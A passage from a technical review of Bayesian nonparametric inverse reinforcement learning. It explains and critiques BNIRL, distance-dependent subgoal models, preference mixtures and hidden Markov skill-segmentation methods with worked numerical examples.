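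Grouping demonstrators by movement before inferring rewards may separate people who share a reward function. For example, two people who walk to the same station from opposite ends of town move very differently, but one reward function explains both. If they are placed in different clusters because of their movements, inferring rewards afterwards will not merge those clusters, whereas a method that groups by reward can put them together.

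### Preference comparisons

Developers train language models on another kind of evidence about what people want. They show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that predicts the choices. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a softmax over two options, in which the probability of preferring one response over another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. People's tastes differ, so a single reward function fitted to all their judgements has the same fault as one fitted to two drivers.

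Several methods therefore fit a mixture, usually with a fixed number of groups. *MiCRo* (2025) uses K Bradley–Terry models and lets the weight of each depend on the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *MoPLEx*, found that when people from k groups rank m responses, two different mixtures can predict exactly the same rankings if m is at most 2k − 1. In his synthetic tests, mixtures fitted to pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing at recovering more than two groups, but those fitted to rankings of more than 2k responses recovered the true groups.

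A Dirichlet process prior would not solve this problem. If two mixtures predict the same data, they have the same likelihood, so any preference for one number of groups over another comes from the prior. A demonstration in Choi and Kim's highway experiment contained 40 actions from one reward function, while a single comparison contains one choice. Assigning all of a person's comparisons to a group together gives the observer more data for each assignment.

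*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) groups people in this way. It puts a Pitman–Yor prior, a generalisation of the Dirichlet process that allows more small clusters, on the grouping of assessors who have each ranked several lists. When the sampler moves an assessor to another cluster, all of that person's rankings move too. One data set had 46 assessors. Each cluster has a partial order, which ranks some items above others and leaves the remaining pairs undecided. The model therefore learns shared orderings but not a reward function that could score a new response.

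Grouping people assumes that they come in types. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) drops this assumption. It gives each type of person a vector of reward weights drawn from an unknown population distribution, which may be continuous, and studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. If tastes vary continuously, there is no true number of groups, but a Dirichlet process mixture would still estimate one, and its estimate would tend to rise as more people were added to the data.

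## One demonstration with many subgoals: the model of Michini and How

When a demonstrator changes goals partway, like the driver who turns back for a forgotten key, the model needs to divide up a single trajectory. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), applied the restaurant rule to individual steps instead of whole trajectories. In their model, BNIRL, each observation is a state-action pair, which records the action the demonstrator took in a particular state. Each cluster of steps has its own subgoal, so the driver's steps toward the office can form one cluster and the steps back home another.

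### A reward at a single state

A subgoal in BNIRL is a single state g, with the simplest reward function that could represent it:

R(s) = c if s = g, and R(s) = 0 otherwise

where c is a positive constant. On a grid of 400 squares, a general reward function has 400 numbers to estimate, and a subgoal is one choice out of at most 400. Michini and How reasoned that if the model can divide a complicated demonstration into the right groups of steps, a trivial reward function will explain each group. The difficulty moves from finding a complicated reward function to finding the groups. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, went further and claimed that combinations of these one-state rewards can reproduce any behaviour that richer reward functions can.

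A single reward function over places explains some behaviour poorly. Suppose a person does a round of errands and ends up back at home, and that every move succeeds. Staying at the place on the round with the highest reward earns that reward at every step, so carrying on can't earn more. Carrying on is equally good only if every place on the round has the same reward, and then the person had no reason to leave home. With several subgoals, each stretch of the round has its own destination.

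The demonstrator chooses actions by the softmax rule, using the Q-values for the current subgoal. (This report writes β for the demonstrator's reliability and α for the concentration parameter, where Michini and How write α and η.) In a world without noise, a step toward a subgoal d steps away is better than standing still by cγᵈ. Doubling c has the same effect as doubling β, so only their product affects the demonstrator's behaviour. In this model, the demonstrator also acts more randomly when the subgoal is far away, which makes a series of purposeful steps more probable under a near subgoal than under a distant one in the same direction. With γ = 0.99, the value Michini and How used, the advantage of stepping toward the subgoal falls from 0.99c beside it to 0.82c at a distance of 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, it would fall to 0.12c at that distance.

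### The joint probability

For a demonstration with states s and actions a, the model's joint probability of the actions, the assignments z and the subgoals g is

P(a, z, g | s) = P(z | α) × ∏ P(gⱼ) × ∏ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g(zᵢ))

The first factor is the probability of the whole grouping under the restaurant rule. The first product is over the clusters and contains the prior probability of each subgoal. The second product is over the steps, and π is the softmax probability of the action given the subgoal of that step's cluster.

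Michini and How describe this as a model of the state-action pairs, but as Šošić and colleagues pointed out, it models only the actions and takes the states as given. It doesn't require the demonstrator to reach one subgoal before starting on the next, or to pursue the same subgoal for two steps in a row. The restaurant rule does not depend on the order of the steps or where they happened, a weakness that Šošić and colleagues set out to correct.

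### Updating the assignments

The Gibbs sampler alternates between the assignments and the subgoals. For each step i, the weight of joining cluster j is

nⱼ × π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ)

where nⱼ counts the other steps in the cluster. Suppose that 30 of the driver's other steps belong to the office cluster and 10 to the home cluster. A step with probability 0.05 under the office subgoal and 0.8 under the home subgoal gets weights of 1.5 and 8, so it probably joins the home cluster. A step that is equally probable under both gets weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and usually joins the office cluster, only because that cluster is larger. Many steps are ambiguous in this way, since a road often leads toward several places.

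For a new cluster, the exact weight is α times the likelihood averaged over all the candidate subgoals. Michini and How instead draw one subgoal from the prior and use its likelihood. Neal warned against this shortcut unless the sampler also keeps the old subgoal as the candidate whenever a step was alone in its cluster. In the earlier example with 50 locations, the shortcut would open a new cluster less than 2% of the time, compared with 31% for the exact update. The exact average is easy to compute here because there are finitely many candidates and the algorithm has already solved the planning problem for each. The later sampler by Šošić and colleagues computes this average.

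### Updating the subgoals

Given the steps in cluster j, the sampler redraws its subgoal from

P(gⱼ | z, a, s) ∝ P(gⱼ) × ∏ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ)

with the product running over the steps in the cluster. The 2012 paper prints a sum of likelihoods in place of this product. The sum is wrong. The derivation starts correctly, from the joint probability of all the cluster's actions given its subgoal. Once the subgoal is known, the actions are independent of each other, and the probabilities of independent events multiply. The paper's own joint probability multiplies them too, and Šošić and colleagues give the product when they derive the same kind of update.

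In the earlier example of ten steps that each favour one goal by 2 to 1, the product gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for that goal, and the sum gives only 2 to 1. The sum would still give 2 to 1 after a hundred steps, so more data would not make the subgoal's location any more certain. The sum is probably a misprint, because a sampler that used it would have scattered its subgoals over many squares, whereas the sampler in Michini and How's experiments settled on the correct ones.

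### Only places the demonstrator visited

The sampler needs a list of candidate subgoals. Michini and How's Proposition 1 supplies it by assuming that only states in the demonstration have a nonzero prior probability of being subgoals. They explain that this assumes the demonstrator reaches each subgoal eventually, though not necessarily by the best route.

The model can therefore have any number of clusters, but their subgoals come from a finite set. If the demonstrator visited 60 different squares, there are 60 candidate subgoals. Two clusters can have the same subgoal, so there can be more clusters than distinct subgoals, although the restaurant rule makes this rare by favouring the larger cluster.

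The restriction is harmless if the person finishes every part of a job while being observed, but not if they give up, are interrupted, or have not arrived yet. If the recording of the driver with the forgotten key ends back at home, the office is not a candidate goal, so the model has to explain the outward trip with a place on the road, most likely one close to where the driver turned around. The model has the same problem as one with a fixed goal set, except that the data now determine the set. An assistant that has to infer where a person is heading before they arrive would need exactly the candidates that Proposition 1 rules out.

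The restriction can also inflate the number of subgoals. Šošić and colleagues illustrate this with two schematic examples. In the first, two trajectories head for the same distant goal but stop before they reach it. A model that allows unvisited subgoals can explain both with one subgoal, but one restricted to visited states needs a separate subgoal for each. In the second, an agent makes a detour on its way to a goal and then resumes its journey. Without the restriction, the stretches before and after the detour can share a subgoal.

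A shorter list of candidate subgoals also makes each new subgoal more probable. If H is uniform over 400 squares and only one of them explains a step, the average likelihood contains a factor of 1/400. If H covers only 75 visited squares, the factor is 1/75, so a new cluster for that step gets more than five times the weight. The candidates come from the same demonstration that the model is used to explain, as Šošić and colleagues noted when they wrote the subgoal prior as conditional on the visited states. The prior therefore already contains some information about where the demonstrator's actions led.

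### The convergence theorem

Michini and How's Theorem 1 uses a loss of 0 if every assignment and every subgoal is correct and 1 otherwise. (The 2012 paper swaps the two values. Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), corrects them.) If the model generated the data, then as the number of iterations grows, the most probable of the sampled configurations minimises the expected loss.

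The proof has two steps. First, the configuration with the highest posterior probability minimises the expected 0–1 loss, because that expected loss is one minus the probability of being entirely correct. Second, the sampler eventually visits that configuration, because every update gives every option a nonzero probability. The second step depends on updates that leave the correct posterior unchanged, which the one-draw shortcut does not ensure.

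The theorem gives conditions under which the sampler finds the peak of the posterior, but that peak may not match the demonstrator's actual subgoals. For them to match, the demonstrator would have to choose a new subgoal at every step according to the restaurant rule, and every real subgoal would have to be among the candidates. If the office has a prior probability of zero, the sampler will never find it, however many iterations it runs.

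The peak can also be a poor summary when the model is correct. If 20 steps are each equally probable under two subgoals, even the best complete assignment has only about one chance in a million of being right at every step. The number of subgoals in the most probable configuration can also differ from the most probable number of subgoals, because the probability of a number is a sum over all the configurations that have it. An observer who wants to know how many subgoals there were should count clusters across the samples, not just at the peak.

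### Solving each planning problem once

Most methods for inverse reinforcement learning solve at least one planning problem per iteration, and the number of iterations they will need is not known in advance. BNIRL solves one planning problem for each visited state before sampling begins, and stores the Q-values for the sampler to look up. The number of planning problems therefore depends on the size of the demonstration and does not grow with the number of iterations.

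Any finite list of candidates would allow this, and Proposition 1 makes the list short. One of the experiments had five demonstrations of 15 actions each, so there were at most 75 planning problems instead of 400 for the whole grid. The start-up phase took 15.3 seconds. At the same rate, planning for all 400 squares would have taken more than 80 seconds.

According to Michini, BNIRL has the advantage over the other methods when the demonstration is short and contains many subgoals. When there is a lot of data and only one goal, BNIRL does unnecessary computation because it plans for every visited state, while the other methods only have to find one simple reward function.

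Each planning problem still becomes harder as the world grows, and in Michini's tests, solving them in full became extremely slow beyond about 1,000 states. He therefore planned only around the demonstration. His algorithm starts with the demonstrated states and their neighbours, solves the planning problem there, simulates an agent that follows the solution, adds any new states the agent reaches, and repeats until there are none. On grids of more than 1,000 states, this was roughly ten times faster than full planning and only slightly less accurate. Because the list of candidates is known at the start, he could also divide the planning problems among 25 processor cores. *Scalable Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, Cutler and How, 2013) adapted the method to continuous states and actions.

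### Subgoals defined by features

Michini and How also define feature subgoals, for worlds where each state has a list of whole-number features. A feature subgoal is the set of all states with the same feature values, each of which has the reward c. If the features record whether a square has a litter bin and whether it is outdoors, "any outdoor bin" is a single subgoal. A state subgoal is the special case in which every state has its own feature.

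Proposition 1 still applies, but to combinations of feature values instead of individual states. This loosens the restriction considerably, since a visit to one outdoor bin makes all outdoor bins possible goals. It also makes the results depend on the modeller's choices again, because the features determine which places count as the same goal.

### Three tests on a grid

Michini and How tested the model in a 20×20 grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay where it was, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. The simulated demonstrators always chose the best action. The score counted the demonstrated steps at which the learned policy would have chosen a different action. It covered only the steps each method had learned from, not new situations.

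In the first test, the demonstrator headed for three squares in turn and chose the next one only after reaching the current one. The average loss over 25 runs reached its minimum after about 40 iterations. After 100 iterations, the most probable subgoals were the three correct squares, but some steps that could have served more than one subgoal were still not clearly assigned to one.

The demonstrator reached all three squares, so Proposition 1 was true by construction. Šošić and colleagues later analysed the same data with a model that has a different likelihood. For the part of the path that went round the right-hand end of a wall, their posterior for the subgoal covered a large area above the wall, because any subgoal there would have produced the same walk. BNIRL's precision in locating the subgoals probably comes largely from its short list of candidate subgoals and its preference for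 nearby ones.

The second test used data that suited the competing methods. The true reward was a randomly weighted sum of six features, each the distance to a particular square, and five demonstrations started from the same place. Michini and How compared BNIRL with an apprenticeship learning method by Abbeel and Ng, with maximum margin planning, and with Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. All of them reached about the same loss, although the Bayesian method needed about 100 iterations and the others no more than 20. The table gives the running times, with the iteration counts and totals from Michini's thesis:

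| Method | Iterations | Start-up (s) | Each iteration (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 10 | 15.3 | 0.21 | 17.4 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10 | 0.42 | 1.65 | 16.9 |
| Maximum margin planning | 20 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian IRL | 105 | 0.56 | 3.27 | 344 |

Michini chose an example in which BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method would have similar total run times, so the start-up and per-iteration times are more informative. They show how BNIRL shifts computation to the start. None of the code was optimised, so the times show only general trends.

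Equal loss on these data is mild evidence for BNIRL. It shows that several simple subgoals can fit behaviour that one smooth reward function produced, but the loss counts only the demonstrated steps, which favours a model that can add subgoals whenever the fit is poor. The version with feature subgoals did equally well, but this was a poor test of it because six distances usually identify a single square, so most feature subgoals were the same as state subgoals.

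In the third test, five demonstrations followed a loop from the bottom of the grid through three other squares and back. The three competing methods never converged. Both versions of BNIRL performed almost as well as before, and the most probable subgoals were the four correct squares, including the start.

The competing methods were bound to fail because each looked for a single reward function and the data came from four. The test shows the benefit of allowing several reward functions within one demonstration, but not of leaving their number open, because Michini and How did not include a method with a fixed number of several subgoals. A version with four subgoals, or a generous limit such as ten, might have done as well.

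The count of four subgoals is also hard to interpret without the concentration parameter, which Michini and How do not report. One trip around the loop takes at least 34 moves, so the five demonstrations contained at least 170 steps. With α = 1, the restaurant rule alone gives an expected 5.7 clusters among 170 observations. This expected number also depends on how often the observer records the demonstrator's position, because each step is a separate observation. Recording the same walks twice as often would raise it by about 0.7, even though the demonstrator's subgoals would be the same.

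## Subgoals that depend on place and time: the model of Šošić and colleagues

Šošić and colleagues trace several faults of BNIRL to the restaurant rule, which does not account for where or when each step happened. Suppose the sampler has correctly sorted all 40 steps of the driver's journey, 30 toward the office and 10 toward home, and an observer wants to predict what the driver would do at a corner missing from the recording. With α = 1, the rule gives the office a probability of 30/41, or 73%, home 24% and a new subgoal 2%. These probabilities are the same whether the corner is beside the office or beside the driver's house. Michini and How proposed averaging the predicted actions over the subgoals, but the weights in that average are also the same everywhere.

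Ignoring time makes the model sensitive to noise. If the driver swerves around a parked van on the way to the office, the sideways step may fit the home subgoal better. A person would dismiss the swerve because the steps just before and after it lead to the office, but the restaurant rule ignores which steps are close together in time. The model also does not represent the order of the subgoals. Michini and colleagues later added a procedure, the waypoint method, that orders the subgoals after inference. At that stage it cannot correct a wrong grouping, and it cannot combine several recordings that do not line up in time.

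BNIRL also handles repeated visits badly. The driver who turns back for a key crosses the same junction twice, once eastward and once westward. If the driver's goal changed in between, it is correct to give the junction two subgoals. If the goal stayed the same, an action that is best on the first crossing is also best on the second, so one of the two crossings was probably a mistake. BNIRL does not distinguish these cases, so Šošić and colleagues built a separate model for each.

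### Links instead of tables

Both models use a prior from Blei and Frazier (2009), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*. In the ordinary process, each customer chooses a table. In the distance-dependent process, each customer chooses another customer to sit with, or chooses to sit alone:

P(i links to j) ∝ f(dᵢⱼ)  and  P(i links to itself) ∝ α

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from observation i to observation j, and f is a decay function that never increases with distance and is zero at infinite distance. It might fall exponentially, or be 1 inside a window and 0 outside. According to the review *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023), the choice of f determines how the process behaves. The links are independent of each other. Observations connected by a chain of links, whichever way the links point, form a cluster, and each cluster draws one subgoal from the base distribution.

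Take four consecutive steps of the driver's journey. Let each step link only to earlier ones, with a score of 1 for the step just before it, 1/2 for the one before that and 1/4 for the one before that. With α = 1, the probabilities are:

| | Links to itself | Links to step 1 | Links to step 2 | Links to step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Step 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| Step 3 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | – |
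| Step 4 | 4/11 | 1/11 | 2/11 | 4/11 |

If the driver changed subgoals once, halfway through, the clusters are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. This grouping requires step 2 to link to step 1, step 3 to itself and step 4 to step 3, so its probability is 1/2 × 2/5 × 4/11 = 4/55. If the driver alternated between two subgoals, the clusters are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, with probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 2/11 = 1/55. The restaurant rule gives both groupings a probability of 1/24, because each has two clusters of two steps.

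Swapping steps 2 and 3 turns one grouping into the other, so an exchangeable prior must give them the same probability. The new prior gives the first grouping a higher probability, which is sensible for one person's errand because people usually pursue one purpose for a while before taking up another.

Under the restaurant rule, an unobserved data point can be left out without changing how the others cluster. The new process loses this property too. With the scores above, steps 1 and 3 share a cluster with probability 1/3 if the model leaves out step 2. If the model includes step 2, the probability rises to 2/5, even when nobody knows what the driver did at that step, because step 3 can now also reach step 1 through step 2. Blei and Frazier argue that this is sometimes right. For example, disease is more likely to spread between two cities if there is a third between them, whether or not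 anyone has data from the third.

### A subgoal for each place or for each moment

The spatial model, ddBNIRL-S, is for agents whose intentions do not change, and it attaches the links to states. On a grid of 400 squares, each square links to another square or to itself, and all squares in a cluster share a subgoal. The driver's junction therefore has one subgoal, however often the car crosses it. Squares that the demonstrator never visited also have links, so they belong to clusters too.

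The temporal model, ddBNIRL-T, is for intentions that change over time. It attaches the links to the recorded steps, as BNIRL does with subgoals, and defines the distance between two steps as the time between them. The junction can then have one subgoal on the way out and another on the way back.

Even apart from its different likelihood, the temporal model is not quite a strict generalisation of BNIRL. Šošić and colleagues say it is, because the distance-dependent process contains the ordinary one as a special case. But Blei and Frazier recover the restaurant rule by giving every earlier observation a score of 1 and forbidding links to later ones, whereas the temporal model ignores the direction of time between steps and so allows links to later steps too. With all scores and α equal to 1, it puts two steps together with probability 3/4, where the restaurant rule gives 1/2. The difference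 matters little in practice. In the four-step example, two-way links make the single change about six times as probable as alternation, instead of four times.

Which model fits can depend on what the observer records. Šošić and colleagues point out that an agent may seem to change its mind only because the observer's description of the state is incomplete. If the state includes whether the key is in the car, the junction with the key and the junction without it are different states. A single fixed policy then explains the whole drive, and the spatial model can represent that policy.

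### Distance in steps

The spatial model needs a distance between states. Šošić and colleagues use the hitting time, which is the expected number of steps from state i to state j for an agent that does its best to reach j. Straight-line distance would work for a driver on open ground, but the hitting time also accounts for walls and applies to states with no physical location, such as the stages of a recipe. It can differ between the two directions, as on a one-way street.

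The hitting times can be computed from the subgoal policies that the likelihood already requires, so they add little computation if every state is a candidate subgoal. If the modeller saves planning time by restricting subgoals to visited states, as Michini and How did, computing the hitting times still requires policies for the other states.

A score that falls to zero builds in the assumption that the demonstrator approaches each subgoal from only one region. People reach a station from every side of town. To allow for this, Šošić and colleagues mix the decaying score with a constant κ between 0 and 1:

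f(d) = (1 − κ) f₀(d) + κ

where f₀ falls toward zero. Distant places can then still link to each other, and the model can use one subgoal in several places.

### Relative advantages

One fault of BNIRL's softmax likelihood is that a larger reward at the subgoal makes the demonstrator look more reliable, although the task is no easier. The layout of the world has a similar effect. Moves sometimes fail, but an agent trying to stay on a corner square drifts off it less often because walls block two sides. It therefore collects the reward there more often, which acts like a larger reward. When Šošić and colleagues applied this likelihood to a path running straight up a grid, it gave high probability to the upper corners, even though the path did not point to them.

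Their remedy rescales the Q-values at each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1:

Q•(s, a | g) = (Q*(s, a | g) − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are over the actions available in s, and the softmax rule then uses Q• in place of Q*. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no effect, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Adding a constant to all rewards has no effect either. Šošić and colleagues present this as a second improvement, but it is already true of the ordinary softmax, where the constant adds the same amount to every Q-value and cancels.

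With the new likelihood, β has the same meaning in every state of every world. If β = log 100, the best action is always 100 times as probable as the worst. Distant subgoals are no longer at a disadvantage, which helps when a recording stops before the demonstrator reaches the goal. The drawback is that the ratio is still 100 when the best action is only slightly better than the worst. Under this likelihood, a driver choosing between two almost equally good roads to the office would take the slightly shorter one 99% of the time.

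### Resampling the links

The sampler goes through the links one at a time. It first removes a link, which can split a cluster in two, and then draws a new one. Linking an observation to itself has weight α. Linking it to j has weight f(dᵢⱼ) if that leaves the clusters as they are. If the link would join clusters A and B, the weight is

f(dᵢⱼ) × L(A ∪ B) / ( L(A) L(B) )

where L is the likelihood of all the steps in a cluster, averaged over the candidate subgoals. Suppose there are 400 equally probable candidates and only one of them explains the steps in A. If the same subgoal is also the only one that explains B, the ratio is 400, because the joined cluster has to find the right candidate once instead of twice. If A and B need different subgoals, the ratio is close to zero. Good evidence for a shared subgoal can therefore outweigh a low score for distance.

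A single new link can move a whole group of observations, while the ordinary sampler moves one at a time and must pass through many poor groupings to make the same change. Blei and Frazier compared the two on documents from *Science* and the *New York Times*, with 100 runs of each. Both samplers had the same target distribution, but the ordinary one got stuck in poor groupings much more often.

The spatial model can predict an action in any state because each sample assigns every state to a cluster. It averages its predictions over the samples and, within each sample, over the subgoals that could explain the state's cluster. For the corner beside the driver's house, the prediction now depends mainly on what the driver did nearby. The temporal model gives a separate policy for each phase of the demonstration, so predicting an action also requires deciding which phase the agent is in.

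### Random worlds with sparse and dense rewards

Šošić and colleagues tested how well the spatial model generalises in randomly generated worlds with 100 states and 10 actions, where each action usually leads to one of a few next states. They varied the number of states with a reward and drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. In each 10-step trajectory, the demonstrator took the best action 90% of the time and another at random otherwise. The learning methods were given only the states, and the subgoal methods inferred the missing actions during learning.

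Šošić and colleagues compared their model with BNIRL, maximum-margin and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and a Bayesian method that learns the demonstrator's policy directly. *Learning Models of Behavior From Demonstration and Through Interaction*, Šošić's 2018 dissertation, develops this last method alongside the subgoal model, as a way to imitate behaviour without inferring intentions. The most useful comparison was with an extended BNIRL that infers subgoals in the usual way and uses distance only afterwards, when it gives each state the subgoal of the nearest demonstrated step.

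When few states had rewards, BNIRL, its extension and the spatial model all did much better than the other methods, especially with little data. As rewards became denser, the two versions of BNIRL got much worse. The extension did better than plain BNIRL, and the spatial model did better than both. These results, averaged over 100 runs, are good evidence that distance helps most when it affects the grouping itself, although the new likelihood may account for part of the gap.

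A dense reward violates the subgoal assumption, since the demonstrator collects rewards everywhere instead of heading for one place. The spatial model still had a lower value loss than all its competitors, including the maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods, which infer a single reward function for the whole world. This is encouraging for forecasting, but accurate forecasts are no evidence that the inferred subgoals are real, because here the model forecast well with subgoals that the demonstrator did not have.

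### A robot arm guided by hand

To collect real data, Šošić and colleagues physically guided a KUKA robot arm through a series of tasks. They kept only the horizontal position of its hand, reduced the recordings to five samples a second, divided the plane into small squares and rounded each movement to one of eight directions.

In one task the arm visited several marked positions and returned to the start. From four recordings, on a grid of 432 squares each two centimetres wide, the spatial model divided the area into regions that matched the stages of the loop. Its predictions followed the loop smoothly and were highly uncertain in the middle, where the arm had never been.

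Šošić and colleagues compared the temporal model with BNIRL on eight data sets. Some paths never crossed themselves, others did so a few times, and the hardest traced a flower whose strokes overlapped, so that only timing could separate them. The researchers divided each recording into segments by hand and took the end of each segment as its true subgoal. At every step, they measured how far the inferred subgoal was from the true one. The temporal model's median error was about one centimetre, the width of a grid square, in most data sets, and on average it was more than 70% lower than BNIRL's.

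That is a large improvement, but the two models differed in both likelihood and prior, and Šošić and colleagues credit both changes. The median is also little affected by the steps around a change of subgoal, where both models made their largest errors and the hand labels were least certain. The result is therefore strong evidence for the locations of the subgoals but weak evidence for when the demonstrator switched between them. Both models had the whole recording, so the test does not measure how soon they could have recognised a subgoal during the movement. The candidate subgoals were again limited to places the arm had visited.

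### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner can use an uncertainty map like the one for the loop to choose which demonstrations to request. In the random worlds, Šošić and colleagues gave the spatial model the demonstrator's action in one state, then let the model choose the state for each further demonstration. They tested three selection rules: choose the state whose predicted actions had the highest entropy, the one whose most probable action was least probable, or the one with the smallest gap between its two most probable actions. Over 200 runs, all three rules reached a low value loss with fewer demonstrations than choosing states at random.

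The method assumes that the demonstrator can start from any requested state, which is easy in a simulation but harder for a person in a town. It looks for states where the next action is uncertain, but the goal can be uncertain even where the action is predictable. For example, if the office and the station lie along the same road, an agent's next move on that road is predictable, but the observer cannot learn from it which of the two the agent wants to reach.

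### Do single-state subgoals suffice?

Šošić and colleagues claim that single-state rewards lose nothing because the number of subgoals is unbounded. In the extreme case, every state could have its own subgoal, which they say can reproduce any policy that is optimal for some reward function. They offer this as an intuition and do not give a rigorous proof.

The claim is true in a world where every move succeeds. If each square's subgoal is the square where the demonstrator goes next, the demonstrated move reaches the subgoal in one step, so no other move is better.

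The model can fail to explain a sensible choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a visitor would be happy with either of two cafés, A and B, and three buses are waiting. A shuttle goes to A or B with equal probability. Another bus goes to A but breaks down 40% of the time, and a third goes to B with the same risk. The trip ends wherever the bus stops. The visitor should take the shuttle, which always ends at a café. But if the subgoal is café A, the A bus is better, because it gets there 60% of the time and the shuttle only 50%. The B bus is likewise better if the subgoal is café B. If the subgoal is the place where buses break down, the shuttle is the worst choice, and if it is anywhere else, all three buses are equally useless. With β = log 100 in the rescaled likelihood, no subgoal gives the shuttle a probability above one in three. Adding subgoals does not help, because the visitor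 makes only one choice and every available subgoal explains it badly. Michini and How's feature subgoals would solve this case, since "any café" could be a single subgoal.

Even where the claim is true, it applies only to behaviour in one fixed world. A chain of subgoals on the dry squares around a puddle can reproduce the route of a walker who avoids it. If the puddle moves, those subgoals still lead the walker around its old position, whereas a reward function with a penalty for puddles would produce a new route. With a subgoal for every square, the model is a table of actions and no longer represents what the walker wants.

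### What the distance has to encode

The new prior no longer assumes that order and place are irrelevant, so the modeller has to decide what counts as near. In the temporal model, the decay function expresses how long a purpose usually lasts. If the scores in the four-step example continue in the same pattern, those of all earlier steps add up to nearly 2, so with α = 1 each step after the first few starts a new cluster with probability close to 1/3. Over 170 steps, the expected number of clusters is 58, compared with 5.7 under the restaurant rule. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces this to about nine, but the number still grows in proportion to the length of the recording. Adding the constant κ slows the growth, because every earlier step then keeps some influence.

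The right decay depends on what is being modeled. Someone assembling furniture may change subgoals every few seconds, and someone driving across the country every few hours. In Blei and Frazier's tests on text, the best decay had a scale of 14 days for a month of newspaper articles and two years for 12 years of conference papers. They compared settings by how well each predicted held-out articles. Šošić and colleagues suggest setting the scale from the duration of the task or from the distribution of distances in the world, which requires no extra data but takes little account of the demonstrator.

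Elapsed time is also an imperfect guide to whether two steps serve the same subgoal. If a cook stops chopping for a ten-minute phone call and then resumes, the steps before and after the call are far apart in time but serve the same subgoal. Hitting times are an imperfect guide too, because places close together can serve different subgoals. A kettle and a toaster on the same counter are a step apart, so under the spatial model a person at either one is likely to be heading for the same place next.

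## Skills that recur across demonstrations: hidden Markov models with an open number of rewards

A hidden Markov model can represent a cook who returns to chopping after a phone call. It treats the goal behind each step as a hidden state that changes from one step to the next with fixed probabilities:

P(zₜ = j | zₜ₋₁ = i) = Λᵢⱼ  and  P(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ = j) = π(aₜ | sₜ, rⱼ)

Here zₜ is the goal at step t, rⱼ is the reward function of goal j, and π is the softmax rule. The transition matrix Λ has a row for each current goal and a column for each next goal. Large diagonal entries make goals persist. The other entries describe which goals tend to follow which, so the model can learn that cooks usually fry after they chop. The distance-dependent links of Šošić and colleagues also make goals persist, but they cannot represent such an order.

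A goal that continues with probability 0.95 at each step lasts 20 steps on average. Persistence also makes the inference less sensitive to noise. Suppose the driver who swerves around a parked van has only two possible goals, office and home, each with this same persistence. Switching to the home goal for one step and back has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05. Keeping the office goal throughout has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, which is 361 times as large. Even if the sideways step is 20 times as probable under the home goal, the odds still favour the office by about 18 to 1.

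### Rows that share their goals

To leave the number of goals open, each row of the matrix has to be a distribution over an unlimited set of goals. Giving each row its own Dirichlet process does not work if the base distribution is continuous, because two rows would never contain the same goal. If frying could follow chopping, for example, it could not follow any other goal.

The hierarchical Dirichlet process solves this with two levels:

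G₀ ~ DP(α₀, H)  and  Gᵢ ~ DP(α, G₀)

The first draw, G₀, is a list of countably many goals with a probability for each. Row i then has its own distribution Gᵢ, drawn with G₀ as the base, so all rows share one list of goals but weight them differently.

Under this prior, a goal is on average no more likely after itself than after any other goal. If G₀ gives chopping a probability of 0.2, the average probability that chopping follows chopping is also 0.2. As a result, the model can create several near-identical goals and switch rapidly among them. The "sticky" version adds a weight κ in favor of each goal following itself, which raises the average for chopping to (0.2α + κ)/(α + κ). With α = 1 and κ = 9, it is 0.92.

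Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, applied the sticky prior to reward functions. They modelled complex behaviour as switching between simpler behaviours, each with its own Markov decision process, and sampled from the posterior. They tested the method on learning, predicting and classifying agents' behaviour in a simulated surveillance scenario.

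The sticky prior still assumes that every demonstration uses the same goals with the same transition probabilities. This is a poor assumption when the demonstrations show different tasks. For example, a person making hot chocolate has no reason to reach for the coffee, even if people in other demonstrations often did.

### A shared pool of skills

Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015) dropped this assumption in *Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning*. They call each reward function a skill. Their method, NPBRS, uses a beta process to let each demonstration have its own subset of an unlimited pool of skills.

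A draw from a beta process is an infinite list of skills, each with a weight between 0 and 1. Each demonstration includes each skill independently, with a probability equal to the skill's weight. The weights do not have to add up to one, because a demonstration can contain several skills. In the version that Ranchod and colleagues use, the expected number of skills with weights between w and w + dw is (α/w) dw, where α is the average number of skills in a demonstration. With α = 2, an average of 1.4 skills have weights above 0.5 and 9.2 have weights above 0.01. Infinitely many have smaller weights, but any one demonstration includes only finitely many skills.

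Averaging over the weights gives a restaurant-style rule, the Indian buffet process. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. Customer i takes each dish that mₖ earlier customers chose with probability mₖ/i, then adds a Poisson number of new dishes with mean α/i. Customers stand for demonstrations and dishes for skills. The table shows the rule for three drinks from a later experiment by Ranchod:

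| Demonstration | Move to pot | Pour | Move to sugar | Move to coffee | Move to cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee with sugar | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Hot chocolate | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Mocha | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Probability in a fourth demonstration | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

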